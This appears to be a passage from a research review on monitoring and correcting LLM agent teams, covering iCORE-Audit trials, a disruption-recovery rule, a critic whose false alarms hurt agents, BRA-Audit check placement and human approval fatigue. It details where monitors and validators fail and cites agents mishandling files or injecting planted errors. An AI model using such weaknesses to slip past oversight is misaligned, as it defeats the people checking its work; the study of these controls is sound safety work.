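Zhang and colleagues report three outcome measures, each from 0 to 1. State quality is averaged over the rounds of a run. Conditional performance is the weighted chance of success for work that has valid evidence, based on the true ability of the agent that holds it. Terminal performance is the weighted share of required work that is correct at the end, so it is the closest of the three to what a user cares about.

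| System | Terminal, controlled | Terminal, real model | Conditional, controlled | Conditional, real model | Quality, controlled | Quality, real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.638 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.392 | 0.684 | 0.586 |
| iCORE-Observe | 0.638 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.392 | 0.684 | 0.586 |
| Interaction-only | 0.662 | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.392 | 0.680 | 0.586 |
| Judge | 0.671 | 0.356 | 0.581 | 0.392 | 0.686 | 0.586 |
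| Task-only | 0.654 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.511 | 0.738 | 0.683 |
| iCORE-Audit | 0.789 | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.872 | 0.799 | 0.850 |

iCORE-Audit raised terminal performance over passive observation from 0.638 to 0.789 in the controlled runs and from 0.356 to 0.667 in the real-model runs. The paper reports these differences as gains of 15.1% and 31.0%, which are percentage points. Passive observation scored the same as no monitor because it sends nothing to the agents and so cannot change what they do.

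iCORE-Audit's gain over the best partial view was smaller. In the controlled runs, the judge stand-in reached 0.671, which was 0.118 below iCORE-Audit. In the real-model runs, the task-only monitor reached 0.495, which was about 0.17 below. This monitor used a task list with capability values and no certificates, yet it achieved nearly half of iCORE-Audit's improvement over no monitor.

Detecting defects did not by itself improve results. In the real-model runs, the interaction-only view identified unsupported work with an F1 of 0.952, yet runs monitored with it ended no better than unmonitored ones. The monitor using this view intervened only on duplicate actions and stalls, so it could not act on most of what the view revealed.

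State quality rose in every task. In the controlled runs, the average gain over passive observation ranged from 0.087 in Decompose and Solve to 0.167 in Capability Assignment. In the real-model runs, it was 0.194 in Capability Assignment, 0.228 in Binary Coverage and 0.371 in Decompose and Solve.

### Which parts of the feedback mattered

The researchers removed parts of iCORE-Audit in a separate set of 90 controlled runs with mixed faults, 18 for each version.

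| Version | Soundness | Stability | Quality | Terminal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full iCORE-Audit | 1.000 | 0.637 | 0.818 | 1.000 |
| Diagnoses of unsupported work only | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.675 | 0.944 |
| Diagnoses of poor assignment only | 0.840 | 0.621 | 0.730 | 0.694 |
| No access to the audit map | 0.840 | 0.621 | 0.730 | 0.694 |
| No validation of certificates | 0.847 | 0.622 | 0.735 | 0.657 |

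Most of the benefit comes from checking the evidence. Terminal performance fell from 1.000 to 0.657 without certificate validation, but only to 0.944, equivalent to one failed run in 18, without diagnoses of poor assignment. Poor assignment evidently did little damage in these tasks as long as the audit still checked the evidence, though it could matter more where a weak agent's output is harder to validate.

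State quality is a poor predictor of how these versions perform. The version limited to unsupported work has the lowest quality in the table, 0.675, but the second-best outcome. The version without certificate validation has a higher quality, 0.735, but the worst outcome. State quality weights soundness and stability equally, although soundness mattered much more here.

The full system's perfect terminal score is also hard to reconcile with its 0.789 in the main controlled runs, which had at most one kind of injected fault at a time. Verifier delay may explain part of the difference, because certificates that arrive two rounds late could easily prevent a chain of four items from finishing within eight rounds. Delay was one of the five conditions in the main runs but was not in the mixture defined for the real-model runs, and the ablations may have used the same mixture.

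The ablations do not separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the recommended action. Doing so would require one version that named the defect without recommending an action, and another that recommended an action without explaining it.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) tests advice to single programming agents on real software repositories, and includes two comparison versions that the iCORE trials lack. One version sends advice every five steps instead of when a monitor detects a problem, which isolates the effect of timing. The other keeps the monitor but sends only prewritten messages, which isolates the effect of tailored advice.

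### Paired tests and costs

Every system faced the same tasks and fault conditions, so Zhang and colleagues could compare them run by run, with 90 pairs in the controlled suite and 18 in the real-model suite. They used a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences, to test whether iCORE-Audit's scores tend to be higher than each baseline's. They applied a Holm correction for the 15 comparisons in each suite (five baselines on three measures).

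All the gains remained significant after correction. For terminal performance, the largest corrected p-value was 0.0087 in the controlled runs and 0.034 in the real-model runs. The 18 real-model pairs probably contain less information than 18 independent tests would, because they come from only three tasks and the model ran at temperature 0, which makes its choices nearly deterministic. Three repeats of a task without injected faults may have been almost identical. The tests also cannot show that the gains would carry over to other tasks.

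The table gives the average cost of a real-model run.

| Measure | iCORE-Observe | iCORE-Audit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 2.67 seconds | 3.13 seconds | +17% |
| Model calls | 14.7 | 18.2 | +24% |
| Prompt tokens | 5,776 | 6,543 | +13% |
| Output tokens | 759 | 877 | +16% |
| Validator calls | 8.2 | 4.3 | −47% |

Model calls rose because repairs can make a run longer. Validator calls fell, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to successful repairs. In the controlled runs, time rose by about 49%, from 0.018 to 0.026 seconds. This overhead is modest, but it was measured with tiny work states and a validator that only compared exact values. It would be different with a validator that ran a test suite or called a large model.

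### A lower bound on performance

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, high state quality guarantees a minimum level of expected performance. The proof needs four assumptions:

- **Performance adds up.** Overall performance is the weighted sum of a non-negative contribution from each evaluated obligation, with weights that total 1.
- **The validator is adequate.** Evidence that it accepts really does indicate correct work.
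- **The capability values are not too optimistic.** If valid evidence supports an obligation's recorded claims, its expected contribution is at least the declared value of the agent that holds it.
- **The team is good enough.** Every obligation has a feasible agent with a value of at least p_min, and p_min is greater than the tolerance ε.

As before, w(q) is the weight of obligation q, J(q) is 1 if valid evidence supports its claims, and S(q) is 1 if its assignment is stable. Let v(q) be the value of its current holder. The proof then takes four steps:

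1. Supported obligations contribute at least v(q) on average, and the others contribute at least 0. Expected performance is therefore at least Σ w(q) J(q) v(q).
2. If an assignment is stable, its holder is within ε of the best feasible agent, so v(q) is at least p_min − ε. Counting only the obligations that are both supported and stable, expected performance is at least (p_min − ε) Σ w(q) J(q) S(q).
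3. For any obligation, J(q) S(q) ≥ J(q) + S(q) − 1. The two sides are equal if at least one of J and S is 1, and otherwise the left side is 0 and the right side is −1. Adding up the weighted terms gives Σ w(q) J(q) S(q) ≥ soundness + stability − 1.
4. State quality is the average of soundness and stability, so the right side equals 2 × quality − 1.

Putting these together gives:

expected performance ≥ 2(p_min − ε)(quality − ½)

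If quality is below ½, the bound is simply 0.

The trials used p_min = 0.65 and ε = 0.05. For iCORE-Audit's average quality of 0.799 in the controlled runs, the bound is 2 × 0.60 × 0.299 = 0.359. The observed conditional performance was 0.785, more than twice the bound. The bound strictly applies to a single state, so using an average only illustrates its size. Even a perfect quality of 1 would raise the bound only to 0.60.

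To check the bound, Zhang and colleagues grouped controlled states by quality. In every group with a positive bound, conditional performance clearly exceeded it. This had to happen if the software was correct, because conditional performance is essentially the sum in step 1, calculated with the true abilities the researchers had built into the simulation.

The school's run shows how the bound can mislead. The lowest best-agent value among its obligations is 0.83, so with a quality of 0.75 the formula gives 2 × 0.78 × 0.25 = 0.39. The price search and the review are the only obligations both supported and stable, and they account for the whole 0.39. But the search is stuck at a login page, and the review is waiting for it. The third assumption fails because the search agent's declared value of 0.90 does not account for the missing password. State quality does not measure progress, so a bound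 based on it cannot show that the work has stalled.

### What happened when the assumptions failed

In 144 further controlled runs, the researchers broke one assumption at a time. A weak validator accepted wrong results with probability 0.65. With shuffled values, each agent had another agent's declared abilities but kept its own true abilities. In the weak team, every agent had 55% of its original ability, and the declared values were lowered to match. The table gives iCORE-Audit's results, with 18 runs per condition. The table's last column applies the formula with the original p_min of 0.65.

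| Condition | State quality | Conditional performance | Terminal performance | Runs that closed all required work | Nominal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.818 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.38 |
| Weak validator | 0.812 | 0.865 | 0.704 | 94% | 0.37 |
| Shuffled values | 0.825 | 0.723 | 0.833 | 78% | 0.39 |
| Weak team | 0.807 | 0.442 | 0.519 | 33% | 0.37 |

State quality barely changed while terminal performance fell by as much as half, so a user who watched only the quality score would have missed the drop. With shuffled values, quality rose slightly because the monitor was comparing agents by abilities they did not have.

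The runs with a weak validator are the most worrying because they produced the kind of plausible but wrong results that monitoring is supposed to prevent. They closed all the required work 94% of the time, but only 70.4% of that work, by weight, was correct. The weak team's failures were easier to notice because two-thirds of its runs did not close all the required work.

None of the averages fell below the nominal bound, so these trials do not contradict the formula. They show that the formula no longer guarantees the minimum once an assumption fails, and that the quality score does not indicate when this has happened.

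### Evidence from larger models

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or critique of the iCORE trials, or tested iCORE with a larger model or on open-ended tasks. The closest evidence comes from studies that test parts of the idea with other systems.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) separates three things that iCORE-Audit combines: showing an agent the work state, telling it what to do, and refusing to commit a faulty step. A single agent carried out a procurement project over 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one partway through and sometimes mentioned finished work again. A run succeeded only if the agent executed every eligible step and no others, and repeated a step only when the user explicitly ordered it.

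The table gives success rates for ten-step projects, with 128 runs per cell. "Reasoning" means the model could think at length before each reply.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction derived from the state | 68% | 84% | 88% |
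| The instruction, plus a gate that refused faulty steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

When these models ran without reasoning, showing them an accurate record helped much less than telling them what the record implied. In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. Agents succeeded in 55% of runs with the accurate checklist and 70% when they kept their own unverified list. These results support iCORE-Audit's practice of sending a specific diagnosis and holding back unsupported changes. The gate's lead over instructions alone is less certain for the 235-billion-parameter model, because part of it comes from a strict scoring rule that counted a step as executed if the agent quoted the step's code while declining to run it.

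The advantage of close control also shrank as the model improved. When Qwen3-235B used reasoning, the difference between instructions and the gate was no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 runs from the transcript alone, provided the instructions said to do each step once. iCORE's large gain with a half-billion-parameter model may therefore be a poor guide to how much it would help a current frontier model.

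Zhang, Kweon and Han also tested matching free text to the right piece of work, a difficulty that the iCORE trials avoided. When another model reworded the user's requests, the system matched about 97.6% of them correctly, but the errors reduced success from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. Deliberately corrupting the recorded state, with an average of about two wrong entries per run, cut success with the gate from 98% to 41%.

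On outside benchmarks, the results depended on whether the state was enough to determine the right action. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a gate based on the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference for the 35-billion-parameter model, which rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise from free text when an action is due, showing it the record worked at least as well as either kind of control. None of these tests involved several agents sharing a work state.

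*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested a team of a planner, an executor and a verifier that shared a limit of 20 command runs on a task from the benchmark TeamBench. Each agent could justify its own commands, but none was responsible for the total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs when it received no count, and in four of five when it could see the live total. When the surrounding software refused the 21st command, no run exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall.

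In another of Heng's experiments, a frontier model had to identify the current value of a setting after three teams had changed it and changed it back. It solved all 40 cases when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, close to the one in three expected from guessing, even with longer reasoning, reviewers or majority votes. Adding one sentence that stated the event restored the score to 40. The result strongly supports feedback that supplies a fact from the record, although Heng designed the cases so that nothing else could help.

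A test on τ²-bench's telecom tasks comes closer to a real repair. After the agent made a required change, the researcher silently undid it. A system that checked only new tool calls scored 0.07, because the agent treated the job as finished. When Heng's software detected the reversal and sent one notice, the agent redid the change in all 15 runs. The software was already able to detect this fault, so the result shows that a capable agent can act on an accurate diagnosis, but not how often a monitor would produce one.

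## When does oversight do more harm than good?

An intervention can fix a run that was going to fail, but it can also cause a run to fail that would have succeeded. In the school's case, a monitor might flag a correct total, and the coding agent might then replace it with a wrong one. Whether monitoring helps overall depends on how often interventions prevent failures and how often they cause them.

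### The disruption–recovery rule

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this trade-off as a simple rule. It compares the results of the same tasks with and without a monitor, using three rates:

- p, the failure rate: the share of tasks that fail without the monitor;
- r, the recovery rate: the share of those failures that succeed with the monitor;
- d, the disruption rate: the share of the unmonitored successes that fail with the monitor.

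Failures make up a share p of all tasks, and the monitor rescues a share r of them, so it gains p·r. Successes make up the remaining 1 − p, and the monitor spoils a share d of them, so it loses (1 − p)·d. Therefore:

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is zero when p·r = (1 − p)·d. Solving for p gives:

break-even failure rate = d / (r + d)

Monitoring helps only if the agents' failure rate is higher than the break-even rate, d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 household tasks, r was about 0.12 and d about 0.56, so the break-even rate was 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. The table uses the same r and d with different failure rates.

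| Failure rate without the monitor | Points gained | Points lost | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% (the pilot) | 10.7 | 6.2 | +4.5 |
| 82.4% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 22.4 | −15.2 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 33.6 | −28.8 |

The lower rows only illustrate the rule, because r and d would probably change along with the failure rate. Chance alone also produces some recoveries and disruptions. If a monitor did nothing and every run failed independently with probability p, a second run would recover a share 1 − p of the failures and disrupt a share p of the successes, so the break-even rate would be exactly p. At a failure rate of 0.89, chance would give a disruption rate of 0.89, well above the pilot's 0.56. A high disruption rate therefore doesn't prove that the interventions caused harm, and the net change in success is better evidence.

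### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic model to predict whether a run will fail, using 7,636 steps from recorded runs. The critic had only 0.6 billion parameters, but it separated failures from successes well on unseen tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94.

The critic then monitored single agents at work. Whenever it predicted a more than 60% chance of failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback) or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. Each agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions per task. The researchers tested four variants, using each intervention with raw and calibrated predictions.

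| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, questions that combine several facts | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, web and tool tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
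| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant beat the unmonitored agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. On GAIA, MiniMax lost 30 points with the least harmful variant and 34.5 with the most harmful. The GAIA test used only 30 tasks and could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more, so smaller losses there are less certain.

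On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, the best variant raised Qwen's success by 2.8 points (p = 0.014). The smallest change the test could reliably detect was 4 points, and the researchers treat the result as a sign of the effect's direction, not its precise size. Three of the eight variants for the other two models slightly reduced success.

### Why the interventions failed

The critic raised frequent false alarms despite its high AUROC, which measures how well a critic ranks cases, not how often it raises an alarm at a given threshold. Without the critic, Qwen solved 58 of 100 HotPotQA tasks. With the critic, 78 of the same 100 tasks had at least three interventions, so at least 36 of the tasks Qwen could solve alone did too. In a separate comparison, Qwen succeeded on 51% of tasks with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interventions.

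The false alarms did more harm because they came early. Vasudev and colleagues traced every loss on HotPotQA to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one task, the agent was asked which star of the series *Roseanne* appeared in *Scream 2*, and it immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent started searching, the search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA tasks that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Part of the damage therefore came from undoing finished answers under a tight step limit, and designers can avoid this.

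Preventing interventions in the first two steps recovered 2 to 3 points. But delaying interventions does not always help. On ALFWorld, allowing rollbacks only after step 5 reduced Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 4.3%.

The researchers also trained four versions of a 14-billion-parameter critic, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93. These were no better than the small critic's, probably because the training data covered too few kinds of task. The researchers did not test the larger critics on live agents, so the result is weak evidence of what a frontier model could do as a critic.

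Better prediction could at most limit rollback to runs that would otherwise fail. No successful runs would then be disrupted, and the gain would be p·r, the failure rate times the share of failures that rollback rescues. On HotPotQA, the calculated gain was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax, which implies that rollback rescued only 11–18% of failures. A more informative repair than rollback could have a higher maximum gain.

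Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have gained more, between 6.7 and 11.0 points, but this also assumes a perfect judge. Using the critic's scores to choose between a successful and a failed run gave the correct choice in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

### How far to trust a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor, then deploying it only if the failure rate is safely above the break-even rate. This is sensible advice, but their own pilot shows how rough the estimates can be.

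The rule's gain of 4.5 points at an 89% failure rate only restates the pilot's measured gain of 4.7 points using rounded rates, so it is not a forecast. The figures are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three runs each) and 16 successes, nine of which the monitor disrupted. With only 16 runs to estimate it from, the disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%, which alone would put the break-even failure rate anywhere from about 73% to 87%.

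On the full set of 202 tasks, Qwen failed 94.2% of the time without the critic. From that baseline, the pilot's rates would predict a gain of about 8 points. Rollback did produce a gain, but only of 1.1 points with calibration and 2.1 points without it.

The study's breakdown of recoveries and disruptions by model is even less reliable, so the success rates are safer evidence. The breakdown lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would mean almost no net change, but MiniMax's success rate fell by at least 25 points on both.

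### Why did iCORE's trials find gains?

iCORE-Audit improved results in every comparison that Zhang and colleagues report, so its trials seem to contradict these findings. One possible explanation is that their software injected faults so often that there was a great deal to rescue. The disruption–recovery rule can test this if p, r and d refer to shares of required work instead of whole tasks.

In the real-model trials, about 64% of the required work was wrong or missing without intervention. At the pilot's rates of recovery and disruption, monitoring would have reduced the share of correct work by about 12 points. iCORE-Audit raised it by 31 points, so it must have recovered at least 48% of the failures (0.31 / 0.64), and more if it disrupted any correct work. The same calculation for the controlled trials gives at least 42%. A high rate of faults therefore cannot explain the gains by itself.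 The repairs must also have worked far more often than the rollbacks on HotPotQA.

Several differences could account for this:

- **The feedback was specific.** iCORE-Audit named the defect and recommended an action, while the critic's warning did neither.
- **The faults were easy to repair.** Missing evidence has an obvious remedy, whereas an agent that cannot find a fact may fail again however often it retries.
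- **False alarms were almost impossible.** The monitor and the answer key used the same rules.
- **The agents needed more help.** They ran on a very small model, so a good recommendation could make a large difference.

Vasudev and colleagues also tried longer feedback, which the agent's own model wrote after each alarm. It raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% without the critic, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. But the published template contains only an instruction for the agent to think again, so this did not test state-grounded feedback.

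Their study also used single agents, while iCORE concerns teams. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports gains of up to 17.4% and 20.0% from monitoring and intervention in two multi-agent environments. Live intervention can therefore help teams outside iCORE's trials. None of these studies compares bare warnings with specific diagnoses on the same team at several fault rates, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed to iCORE's gains.

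### Predicting whether an intervention will help

The rule gives an average over many runs, but a monitor has to decide whether to intervene in each one. Two runs can be equally likely to fail and still need different treatment. The school's price search will probably fail because a password is missing, and a hint cannot supply it. The unsupported total is also likely to cause a failure, but asking for a calculation could fix it.

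In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that predicts how much an intervention would improve the result. To train it, they replayed recorded runs to the same point and tried each option: letting the agent continue, handing the task to a stronger agent, or quitting. When a conventional failure predictor put the risk above 0.7, handing the task over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Calibrating the risk score could not separate these cases, because calibration changes the scores but not their order.

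They then ran 300 new ALFWorld tasks with small open models as the agents and GPT-5.4 as the stronger model.

| When the system handed the task to GPT-5.4 | Tasks handed over | Success |
|---|---|---|
| When the predicted risk of failure was high | 48% | 37% |
| When the predicted benefit was high | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The monitor trained on benefits intervened less often and succeeded more often, but its practical advantage is less clear. On a metric that weighted failures as heavily as successes and deducted points for time and handovers, it scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task at the start. In offline tests on mathematics and HotPotQA questions, where the intervention was only a second look by the same model, the benefit was small. The method also needs tasks that designers can replay from the middle, and the researchers tested it only on single agents.

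### Checking every step or waiting for a trigger

Checking every step can catch errors early, but false alarms add up over a long run, as the AgentForesight figures showed. A trigger, such as SupervisorAgent's filter, reduces the number of checks.

The trigger for intervention can also depend on how much damage an action could do. *AgentTether* measures how far an agent's action departs from its goal, and applies the strictest threshold to destructive actions and the loosest to gathering information. It averages recent scores so that one exploratory step does not trigger an intervention. A language model then confirms any high-risk case. For the school, such a system could let the search agent try an odd query but stop it from placing an order.

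Designers can also set a limit on false interventions for the whole run. *Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor with such a limit, using a statistical method based on betting. In the standard version of this method, the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that the run is faulty. If the bets are fair or unfavourable on sound runs, an alarm set at 20 units will go off on at most 5% of those runs, however many steps they have. The guarantee depends on this condition holding for the runs the monitor will see, and a stricter limit makes the monitor slower to detect real faults.

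### BRA-Audit: where to place a limited number of checks

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that decides where to place checks when a workflow can run only a few. The scheduler uses a graph of which outputs depend on which. It weights each output by the number of rounds since the agent that produced it was last checked, multiplied by the number of outputs that output could affect, including itself. It then estimates how much unchecked material reaches each point in the workflow and places checks where they would remove the most of it.

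Suppose the school's workflow is a chain in which the price list feeds the total, the total feeds the chart, and the chart feeds the review. If no agent has been checked more recently than another, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. In a chain, the benefit of a check equals the combined weight of everything up to that point times the number of later outputs.

| Place of the check | Weight up to that point | Later outputs | Benefit |
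|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Chart | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Review | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The best place for a check is the total, because a check there also covers the price list and still comes before two other outputs. The auditor, a language model, reads everything since the previous check. If it finds a fault, the system blocks the affected outputs, returns to the last trusted point and runs that part again. BRA-Audit also always checks the final result, and that check counts towards the budget.

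The researchers told 20% of the agents to inject errors, which reduced accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning questions, from 92.0% to 39.3%. The table shows how results changed with the share of outputs checked, on BBH and on a task where agents develop research ideas. The researchers measured false alarms in separate runs without injected errors.

| Outputs checked | BBH score | BBH tokens | Research score | Research tokens | False alarms, BBH | False alarms, research |
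|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 6,900 | 0.757 | 33,200 | 0% | 0% |
| 40%, placed at random | 0.820 | 8,010 | 0.821 | 37,400 | Not given | Not given |
| 40%, placed by BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 8,180 | 0.902 | 38,500 | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 0.873 | 9,570 | 0.906 | 42,900 | Not given | Not given |
| 100% | 0.893 | 11,310 | 0.897 | 46,800 | 12.0% | 16.0% |

Placing checks well scored 4 points higher on BBH and 8 points higher on the research task than placing them at random, and used only slightly more tokens. Checking everything helped a little more on BBH but did not help on the research task, and it more than doubled the false alarms on both.

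These scores favour heavy checking because every run contained agents told to cause errors. On BBH, raising checking from 40% to 100% increased the score by 3.3 points on runs with injected errors and the false-alarm rate by 7.3 points on clean runs. If every false alarm ruined a correct answer, full checking would beat 40% checking only when more than about 69% of runs contained injected errors. The actual threshold is lower because the system reruns flagged work and often gets it right again.

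BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and multi-agent debate, but those two methods usually scored slightly higher. TrinityGuard, which assigns monitors in advance, matched BRA-Audit's accuracy on BBH with only 2% more tokens, though it did worse on the other benchmarks. On a set of coordination tasks, BRA-Audit used 54,500 tokens per task, about twice as many as a clean run without any checks.

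### What central checking costs

Many workflows send all their results through one orchestrator or auditor. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared such centralised teams with other arrangements across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Their measure of how far errors multiply through a run was 17.2 for agents that worked independently and 4.4 for centralised teams. They attribute the difference to the coordinator catching errors before it combines the results. Central coordination also changes how a team plans and shares work, so catching errors may not explain the whole difference.

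Coordination used up part of a fixed budget, which reduced performance on some tasks. A centralised team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As with the critic's interventions, adding agents could help less and harm more when performance was already good.

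Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% figure is a rough guide. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) also notes that researchers have rarely compared, under matched conditions, arrangements that fall between full central control and none.

Central checking can also slow a workflow down. If an agent takes 20 seconds per step and one auditor takes 4 seconds per check, the auditor can keep up with five agents. With ten, the agents produce work twice as fast as the auditor can approve it, and the workflow runs at about half speed. iCORE-Audit reports modest overhead, but only from trials with three agents, so its result is weak evidence about workflows with enough agents to overload the auditor.

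Removing the central coordinator can make a workflow even slower. *Generative AI in Embodied Systems* (2025) found that the number of model calls grew in proportion to the number of agents under central planning, but with the square of the number of agents when they coordinated among themselves. However, success under central planning fell sharply as teams grew. The study was about planning, so it is only indirect evidence about the overhead of checking.

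### When people have to review the alarms

People have limited attention, so sending them every doubtful action can make their review less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users who must approve one prompt after another stop looking closely at what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. The reviewing load grows with the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers can come to trust the system too much and eventually lose the skills they need to check it.

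Incident reports suggest that problems with user review lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that such problems contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. Some incidents involved both problems. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often review prevents harm.

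Asking for fewer approvals can be safer because tired reviewers miss more. In an invented example, agents take 500 actions a day, five of them harmful. If a monitor sends all 500 to a tired reviewer who notices 30% of the harmful ones, the reviewer stops an average of 1.5 harmful actions a day. If it sends only the 20 most suspicious, which include four of the five harmful ones, and an alert reviewer notices 90% of those four, the average rises to 3.6. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by modelling fatigue on scored agent actions, but it did not test human reviewers.

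People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to move from approving each step to watching for problems, which works only if they can see the problems in time.

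### Sending only selected findings to people

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested a way to choose which findings people see by sorting them into four severity levels. People investigate the two most serious levels, while software tracks the rest, with periodic sampling of the less serious faults.

In 220 runs of a system that audits company accounts, the monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the rules sent 243 of them (2.3%) to people. Of those, 220 came from a fault in the test software, which had counted hidden system files as missing documents. The other 23 pointed to variable behaviour in the audit system itself.

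Repetition also accounts for much of the large reduction. One monitor produced 10,057 of the findings, about 46 per run, because the system treated every document as an invoice. Grouping these findings into one defect would have removed most of the review work without any severity levels. The designers had also set the severity of each monitor's findings in advance, so the rules mainly sorted findings by monitor.

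The researchers planted accounting errors in 100 of the runs, but the monitors' findings on those runs looked the same as on matching clean runs. The test therefore measured how much work the method saved reviewers, but the findings would not have helped them locate the planted errors. All the monitoring happened after the runs finished, so it could not have stopped an error in progress.
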